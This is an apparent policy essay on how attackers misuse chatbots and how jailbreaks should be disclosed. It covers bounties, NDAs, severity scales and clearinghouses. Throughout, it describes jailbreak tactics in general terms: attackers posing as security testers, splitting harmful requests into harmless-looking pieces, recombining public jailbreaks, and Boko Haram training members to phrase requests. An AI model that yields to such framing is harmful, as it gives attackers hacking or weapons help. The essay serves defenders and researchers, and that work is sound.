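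Attackers whose methods worked had mostly lied about who they were. APT31, a hacking group linked to China, posed as a cybersecurity expert and got Gemini to analyze software flaws and plan tests of them, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Google report. Anthropic said the state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code in September 2025 similarly claimed to be testing defenses for a security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Russian-speaking criminals, after ChatGPT refused their direct requests, had asked for harmless pieces of code and assembled them.

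Researchers have written about false roles and split requests too. But swindlers lied about their purpose long before language models existed, and splitting up a request is an obvious next step after a refusal. The attackers could easily have found both tactics by trial and error, so these cases are weak evidence that they used the research.

Some attackers don't need to deceive the model. Google found malware called HONESTCUE that uses Gemini to write part of its code while it runs. The request to Gemini is harmless on its own, and only the program that uses the answer is malicious. The malware's makers therefore had no use for published jailbreaks, and blocking every known one would not have stopped them.

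Many attackers still want the better hosted models, although Van hamme reasonably expected them to prefer open-weight models without refusals, because they have to replace a jailbreak for a hosted model whenever the developer blocks it. Sellers on underground forums advertised Xanthorox as a custom AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but @IT reports that Google's investigators found it combined commercial models, including Gemini, with open-source software. Criminals also steal and resell the keys that give paying customers access to commercial models.

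Google considers access to AI one of the main obstacles for attackers, because the best models and the computers to run AI tools are expensive, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The article also describes a server where attackers managed more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets, including keys to AI services. If access is the obstacle, checking customers' identities and closing stolen accounts may stop more misuse than keeping a jailbreak secret.

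Many criminals attack the software around a model rather than the model itself. CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns* summarizes Google's view in May 2026 that leading models were still hard to compromise directly, while the plugins and other software connected to them had become increasingly vulnerable. Criminals had used old methods of computer crime against AI developers, tampering with software packages the developers use and stealing credentials from those who installed them.

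There is stronger evidence that attackers use tools that security professionals have published. Help Net Security reports that a Chinese-linked espionage group asked Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex for attack scripts, then ran automated attacks with Phalanx, an open-source program for testing network defenses. Xanthorox also included an open-source attack tool, Hexstrike AI. Neither tool was built to attack a model, but both cases support the lesson from software security that finished code spreads to attackers more readily than a description does.

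### Copying models through their answers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that attempts to copy the abilities of Google's models through distillation increased during 2025. According to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers*, the attempts came from private companies and researchers, and Google had not seen state-backed groups attack leading models directly. Google blocked one campaign that had used more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report described an industrial-scale campaign against the company's models.

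Distillation has the clearest origin in research of all the attacks that developers have reported. Researchers developed the technique in public, and developers use it every day. A company that knows how to train a model on text doesn't need an attack paper to realize that the text could come from a competitor's chatbot, so keeping attack papers secret would have prevented few of these attacks.

The large campaigns copy a model's behavior, the part a competitor can sell, whereas Carlini and his coauthors copied a model's last layer. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, describes more generally how the threats academics study don't always match the way companies use AI, partly because papers tend to examine a model alone and companies use it as one part of a larger system.

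### The Boko Haram report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support their call for better handling of jailbreaks with a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, was training its members in jailbreaking. Many news outlets carried the story in the summer of 2026, but it comes from a single study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. ADF Magazine gives the study's title as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*.

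HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the group in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees said both of the group's main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, maintain weapons, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong. Each faction had its own AI unit. One former commander described a team of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered office, answering fighters' questions and training senior commanders.

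Former members told Juelich that foreign instructors, whom they linked to the Islamic State (ISIS), brought laptops and paid accounts and taught commanders how to phrase requests so that the chatbots would answer. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* lists Iraq, Afghanistan and North Africa among the places the instructors came from. ISIS has reportedly offered such training since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

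*Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the method was often to present a request as part of a legitimate project. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that members used several accounts. Neither source connects the training to a research paper.

Attackers are more likely to get their methods from online groups than from published papers. DW cites two researchers who monitor extremism and found supporters of ISIS and of far-right groups sharing prompts on the messaging app Telegram, working out together how to get the answers they wanted, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism got into a technical forum of ISIS supporters and found similar discussions, according to Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek summary of Al Jazeera's reporting. Someone in such a forum may have read a paper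 and passed the idea on, but no one has shown this.

The study is good evidence that a violent group took jailbreaking seriously enough to organize lessons in it, but much weaker evidence that jailbreaking helped the group. Enikos points out that the testimony mostly concerns 2023 and 2024, and doesn't prove that the chatbots' answers were accurate or that the members' plans worked. Developers have since replaced the models of those years. Former members may also misremember, or exaggerate how advanced their group was. About ten of the 27 mentioned AI in connection with explosives. Juelich notes that much information about weapons has been in manuals and online for years, but her main concern is that a chatbot can answer follow-up questions about a user's particular problem.

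The group may not always have needed a jailbreak, either. Commanders asked how a motorcycle could jump a trench of a certain width, which a chatbot would have little reason to refuse. Chatbots may also answer openly dangerous questions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57 percent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. If models answer many such questions without a jailbreak, publishing a new one matters less than it would against a well-defended model.

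### What public techniques can do

FAR.AI's 2026 test shows what attackers could have done with material that was already public, though it doesn't show what they did. A program recombined known jailbreaks and, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, found between tens and hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two weaker of the four models and none in the other two.

The testers were experts, and they wrote software to do the combining. An ordinary criminal could find the same forum posts and still not think of the right combination. But a criminal needs only one working jailbreak, not hundreds.

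Another paper about a simple trick would hardly change what attackers can do with the two weaker models. The public techniques had stopped working against the two stronger ones, so a new method could give attackers something they lacked. Publishing a jailbreak is therefore probably most dangerous for the best-defended models. This also means a developer with weak safeguards can't blame researchers for much of the misuse of its products.

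### Why use of research is hard to measure

Threat reports cover only attacks that someone noticed, and developers notice familiar attacks most easily. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts with published jailbreaks and 100 with methods of their own. A developer that trained its classifier on the published jailbreaks might catch 90 of those attempts but only 10 of the others. It would then report that 90 percent of attempts used published methods, when the true share was half. The attempts it missed are also the ones most likely to have succeeded.

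When attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer has no record of it. Developers also don't have to publish everything they see, and they have more reason to publish cases they have already stopped, which make them look vigilant, than jailbreaks that embarrassingly worked for months. Google publishes reports unusually regularly, but most of their information about chatbots comes from Google's own products and from break-ins that its staff investigated.

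Even a perfect record of who used a published method wouldn't show how much harm its publication caused. Suppose 50 swindlers a month are already jailbreaking a chatbot when a paper describes an easier method. Forty of them switch to it, and 10 newcomers take it up. The records show 50 people using the published method, but 40 of them would have jailbroken the chatbot anyway. Publication has added 10 swindlers and saved the other 40 some time.

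Developers of hosted models could investigate this better than anyone else. A developer could search its usage records for a particular technique and compare how often it appeared before and after the paper. Matches from before publication would show that attackers already had the method, and a sudden rise afterwards would suggest that the paper spread it. The comparison would work best for attacks with unmistakable wording, such as nonsense strings generated by an algorithm, and worst for role-play, which people constantly reinvent. It would miss anyone who had switched to another company's model.

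### When models search for attacks

Whether attackers would learn a technique without its publication used to depend on what people could discover, but AI systems can now do some of the discovering. As of September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers run an operation that was automated from start to finish. But Help Net Security describes a thief who used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

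In November, Google reported a framework called exploit_agent, which it had found on an exposed server. The framework used several AI models to identify the flaws that software updates had repaired, write code to attack those flaws, and run it without human help. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers fully automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. People still had to do other parts of the break-in.

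These systems attack ordinary software, but FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute have shown that the same kind of search works on models. How automated search affects the case for publishing attacks depends on which side has it. In the earlier calculation with a 95 percent fix, attackers had a 50 percent chance of knowing an unpublished method, and the developer needed 18 months to find and fix the weakness alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automated search raises the attackers' chance to 90 percent and that the developer's own search cuts its time to 3 months. If both sides search, the expected harm from not publishing is 0.9 × (3 + 0.05 × 21), or about 3.65 months of full harm.

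| Who searches automatically | Harm if published | Expected harm if kept silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.15 | 9.15 |
| Only attackers | 2.15 | 16.47 |
| Only the developer | 2.15 | 2.03 |
| Both | 2.15 | 3.65 |

Not publishing a weakness is worst when attackers are looking for weaknesses and the developer isn't, because the attackers will probably find it and then have a long time to use it. If the developer is looking too, it will soon find the weakness itself, so publication makes much less difference.

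Developers should be better placed than attackers to find attacks on their own models, if they use their advantages. They have the parameters, can query the model as often as they like, and can start before release. An attacker who searches on a hosted model has to send thousands of suspicious requests, which the developer may notice, and has to pay for them or steal access. But an attacker can instead search privately on an open-weight model and hope that the resulting attack also works on the hosted one.

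Automation also changes which details are worth withholding. The AI Security Institute tested whether its paper revealed too much by watching human engineers try to rebuild the method. A system that can turn a software update into a working attack may also be able to turn a paper into one, so leaving out the code may delay attackers less than that test suggested. Publishing the search program would be riskier than publishing any one jailbreak it finds, because attackers could keep running it to find more.

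## How should an attack be disclosed, and to whom?

Suppose a researcher spends three months developing a jailbreak that makes four companies' chatbots help with hacking. Anyone who has the wording can use it immediately. She can tell one company, several companies, a government or the public, and she can decide how much of the method to reveal.

### Whom she could tell

If she reports the jailbreak to one of the four companies, that company can train a classifier to block it, and attackers learn nothing. But the other three models stay vulnerable. The company may also ignore her report or decide the problem is minor, and nobody else will know enough to object.

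If a researcher finds an attack that works on four companies' models and tells all four, they can repair their models at the same time, but each extra recipient makes a leak slightly more likely. If she tells only one and relies on it to warn the others, that company may not want to give competitors proof that its safeguards failed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share such information, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has led to any repairs.

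A government can press a slow company, warn likely victims and check the fix. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that after Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation independently verified that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique. But officials may act before anyone has settled how serious a jailbreak is. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the Commerce Department issued an order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

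Governments may also prefer to keep a useful technique secret, because their intelligence services break into foreign computers. The US position, which Anthropic quotes, is that responsibly disclosing a new software flaw serves the national interest in "the vast majority of cases", which allows exceptions.

The researcher could also announce that a jailbreak works on four named chatbots without explaining how. Customers could then be more careful, and the companies would have to answer questions from journalists. Attackers would learn which models to try and that looking for the jailbreak is worth the effort. That helps them only a little if finding it takes three months, but if it is a simple trick, the announcement might be the only hint they need. The companies could deny the claim, and other researchers couldn't check it.

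Publishing the whole method after a delay lets others check it and learn from it. The delay helps only if the companies use it to fix their systems, and some attackers will still benefit after publication because they can adapt the method to other models.

She can combine these options. For this jailbreak, she should probably warn all four companies on the same day, set a date for announcing the finding, and describe the technique once the repairs have held up. She should involve a government early if a company does nothing and the possible harm is severe. Any agreements she has signed may limit which of these steps she can take.

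### What the companies accept

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for some jailbreaks, but only if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the work secret.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of its biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The prompt had to work in a new conversation in the Codex desktop app. OpenAI invited some testers and took applications from others between April 23 and June 22, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company turned this into an ongoing private program in July and doubled the reward. From July 28, only attacks on GPT-5.6 were eligible.

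Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to the guarded model and a set of test questions. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened another program for reporting jailbreaks that make the model help with hacking. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA.

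According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and xAI either have no program for reporting flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgment and can't describe the method used to get the answer. Google's form for reporting illegal content comes with a warning that the company may take no action. xAI refers people to the email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

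| Program | What it accepts | Payment | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | $50,000, smaller sums for partial success | No, under an NDA | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks of its guarded models | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing | Yes |
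| Google, Meta, xAI | No jailbreaks | None | No program terms | No program terms |

The researcher's jailbreak is about hacking, so neither biology bounty covers it. Anthropic's unpaid program will accept it if it works on Fable 5, and she may then warn the other companies. She would report it to Google through a feedback button and to xAI by email.

FAR.AI tested known techniques on four models, and the two that held up came from the two companies that pay for jailbreaks. Four models are too few to show that bounties caused the difference. A company that spends heavily on safeguards can also afford to pay people to attack them, and it has less to fear from the results.

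In the summer of 2026, a panel of outside experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded AI companies on risk assessment, a category that covers much more than jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each got a C+, Meta got a D+, and xAI got a D−.

### Payment in exchange for silence

Participants in Anthropic's biology program may say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

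Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A successful jailbreak produces dangerous answers, and details of the classifiers would help attackers evade them. These risks don't end when the company blocks one prompt, because the same technique may still work on another company's model. That is a good reason to keep the technique from the public for longer, but it is also why the other company needs to hear about it. The NDAs don't clearly allow the finder to tell anyone else.

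Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that someone who finds a flaw should stay silent until the developer has had time to fix it. They object that the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) have no end date and, in practice, protect the companies' reputations more than the public. The older custom in software security was an embargo of a few months, during which the finder could privately warn others whose systems had the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

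Anthropic follows that custom for ordinary flaws in its software. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish them, asks only to agree on the timing, and promises never to restrict reports to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think its hacking program is similarly open because the government's suspension of Fable 5 forced the company to show that it could handle such reports. The subject may also explain part of the difference, since software makers can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model has exposed, but nobody can quickly repair the human body's weakness to a new pathogen.

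Strict terms can keep good testers away. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that rejected participants would have no recourse, and one wrote that the work suited him but that the NDA was a lot to ask. It's unclear from a few forum comments how many people stay out, but those who do are still free to post their jailbreaks on social media without warning the company. Anthropic has written that someone who finds a jailbreak and has no legitimate, well-paid way to report it may sell it on the black market.

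Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover only full prompts and harmful answers. People who find a flaw could describe their work in general terms once it is fixed or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies at any time. This seems better than the present arrangement, but it would still carry some risk because a general description can be enough for a skilled attacker. For example, anyone who reads that a classifier fails when a question is scattered through a longer text knows roughly what to try.

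### Why some companies turn jailbreaks away

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both are partly right, since developers can often block a family of related attacks, but none has made a model that resists every new attack.

A company can't begin even a partial repair for a jailbreak it has never heard of, so the difficulty of a complete repair is a poor reason to refuse reports. The number of reports is a better reason, because people jailbreak chatbots for fun, and a company that promised to answer every report would have to read thousands about chatbots telling rude jokes. It could avoid that by accepting only jailbreaks that work on many kinds of seriously harmful request, as the two biology bounties do. Refusing all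 jailbreak reports also lets a company avoid having a record of flaws that a plaintiff could use in court.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

A safety team with fifty reports has to decide which to handle first. Software security staff have a common scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began to draft a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). The result, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and Anthropic calls it an early draft. It has four axes:

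- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for help that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and would do severe harm.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
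- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0.

The assessor adds the scores, and the sum gives a level from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because a fix is unlikely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

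Suppose the invented jailbreak lets the chatbot greatly speed up expert hackers in several kinds of serious attack. It then scores 4 for capability gain and high for breadth. It also scores high for ease of weaponization, because this axis measures only the work left for someone who already has the wording, not the three months spent searching for it. It scores 0 for discoverability while only the researcher and the companies know the method. These scores would probably put the jailbreak at CJS-3 or CJS-4.

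If somebody posts the jailbreak's wording online, its discoverability rises to the full score and it is almost certainly CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives this level to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks. Publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity rating even though the model hasn't changed. If freely available tools can do the same work two years later, the capability gain falls to 0 and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but every scanner detects the flaw today.

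Capability gain measures part of what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, because it depends on what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. It also suits Anthropic, which proposed it. If the company is right that weaker models could do the same work, the technique that led to the Fable 5 suspension would score 0. This doesn't make the axis wrong, but someone other than the developer should decide what counts as already available.

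The moving baseline also means that if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models will be rated less severe, because attackers can use the poorly protected one instead. Each rating may be correct, but together they would reduce the pressure on careful developers to fix their models just when the total danger has grown.

The Frontier Model Forum has since published its own draft scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It rates much the same four qualities from 0 to 3. A technique gets 3 for scope if it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without being redesigned, so the invented jailbreak would probably qualify. If a jailbreak gets 0 for capability gain, the company should still handle it through its ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments until December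 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the members that will use the scale include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the companies would still be rating flaws in their own products on a scale they wrote.

Resilient Cyber raises that objection to Anthropic's draft and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The writer is a founding member of OWASP's own project for scoring AI flaws, so he has an interest too. He also cites as a warning CVSS, a severity score that US agencies long used to set repair deadlines, though it doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. The draft's four axes don't account for where a jailbreak is used, though the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's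 servers than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries.

Several competing scales could also leave companies and officials arguing over which one to use. The two drafts and OWASP's project compete with a score that 0DIN, a bug-bounty program for AI models, describes in *Quantifying the Unruly*.

### Protecting the person who reports

Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its developer's rules, so a researcher could lose her account or be sued for reporting what she found. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules for reporting software flaws, but it alone decides who has acted in good faith. Its program for reporting these flaws excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by email instead, so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who reports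 a jailbreak.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical part matters because a developer's automatic systems may close an account long before a lawyer looks at the case. It is also harder to provide, since a criminal could claim to be a researcher. A university or another trusted body could vouch for the people it knows, though this would do little for a talented amateur without such connections. Many of the paper's authors work outside the companies whose models they study and would benefit from the protection themselves.

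A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system to pass each report to everyone it affects. With a standard form, the researcher in the example could write one report instead of four, and the companies could reproduce the problem more quickly.

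### One place to send a report

In software security, CERT/CC at the Software Engineering Institute already does much of this. Since 1988, it has taken in reports of flaws, worked with affected companies on repairs, and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool an early-stage project that depends on developers' willingness to take part.

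They want an independent clearinghouse that would go further. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and grade each jailbreak by a public standard. It would then warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards the finder could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbreak each model and how long repairs take.

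With a clearinghouse, the researcher would report only once, no company could bury her finding, and nobody with a product to sell would decide how serious it was. But the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of jailbreaks that still worked, so attackers would have good reason to break into it. The length of the embargo would also be hard to set. If three companies repair their models in a week and the fourth does nothing for three months, publishing early exposes the fourth company's users, while waiting lets the slowest company decide when the attack is published. A fixed deadline with rare extensions is probably the best answer, and publishing each company's repair time would show which one had caused the delay.

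Barton-Cooper and Gleave would gain from such a system because they look for jailbreaks. But FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI, so the criticism could hurt Gleave's interests.

### Is a single prompt injection worth reporting?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the owner can fix the flaw during the embargo. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that prompt injection can't be fixed, so reporting each successful prompt privately only creates an illusion of security. The developer blocks the prompt and calls the problem solved, but another prompt works the same day. On this view, a prompt injection resembles malware rather than a software flaw. Security companies share the malware they find so that everyone can look for it, instead of reporting each new virus privately to Microsoft. The essay still recommends private disclosure for mistakes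 in an agent's design, which its developer can correct.

The comparison with malware is weaker than it looks. According to the essay, security companies usually publish a hash of the malicious file, which nobody can run. A hash of a prompt would be nearly useless to defenders, because an attacker could avoid a match by adding a comma to the prompt. To share something useful, a defender has to share the text itself, which attackers could then use.

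Disesdi Susanna Cox also starts from the premise that these attacks can't be patched, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that publishing successful prompts makes nobody safer. She made this case in a November 2025 post, which Miessler (2025) quotes and disputes in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. She argues that defenders who block 50,000 published prompts still face a nearly infinite number of variations, while an attacker can take one of those prompts and modify it until it works. She concludes that security testers who keep public libraries of prompts endanger their own clients.

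Miessler replies that an incomplete defense is still worth having, and that cutting the risk by 50 to 90 percent would be a large gain. He thinks capable attackers already know how to generate and combine prompts automatically. He compares the libraries to Metasploit, a public collection of tools for breaking into computers that defenders also use to test their systems. He adds that the testers he knows never publish the exact prompts that worked on a client. Miessler does this kind of testing himself. His evidence that such tools help defenders more than attackers comes from research by his own AI system, and he calls the results mixed.

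Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unpatchable". According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But the proof doesn't show how long an attacker must search for a prompt that works, and developers have already made that search much longer for some models. A single prompt can help them do this if they train a classifier on variations of it.

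The reason for sending an attack prompt to the developer doesn't justify publishing it. Most customers don't need the wording, because a company can restrict what its assistant may do as soon as it knows the assistant is vulnerable. A demonstration with the exact text removed warns them of this, although a developer that doubts the claim should get the full prompt. Researchers who test defenses also need real prompts, but they can use ones that no longer work on products in use.

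Cox's worry about public libraries of attack prompts applies mainly to poorly defended systems. The owner of such a system could test it against the published prompts before attackers use them, but many small companies that add an assistant to their website have nobody to do that. In their case, the library mostly helps attackers, unless the company that supplies the model uses the prompts to run tests for them.
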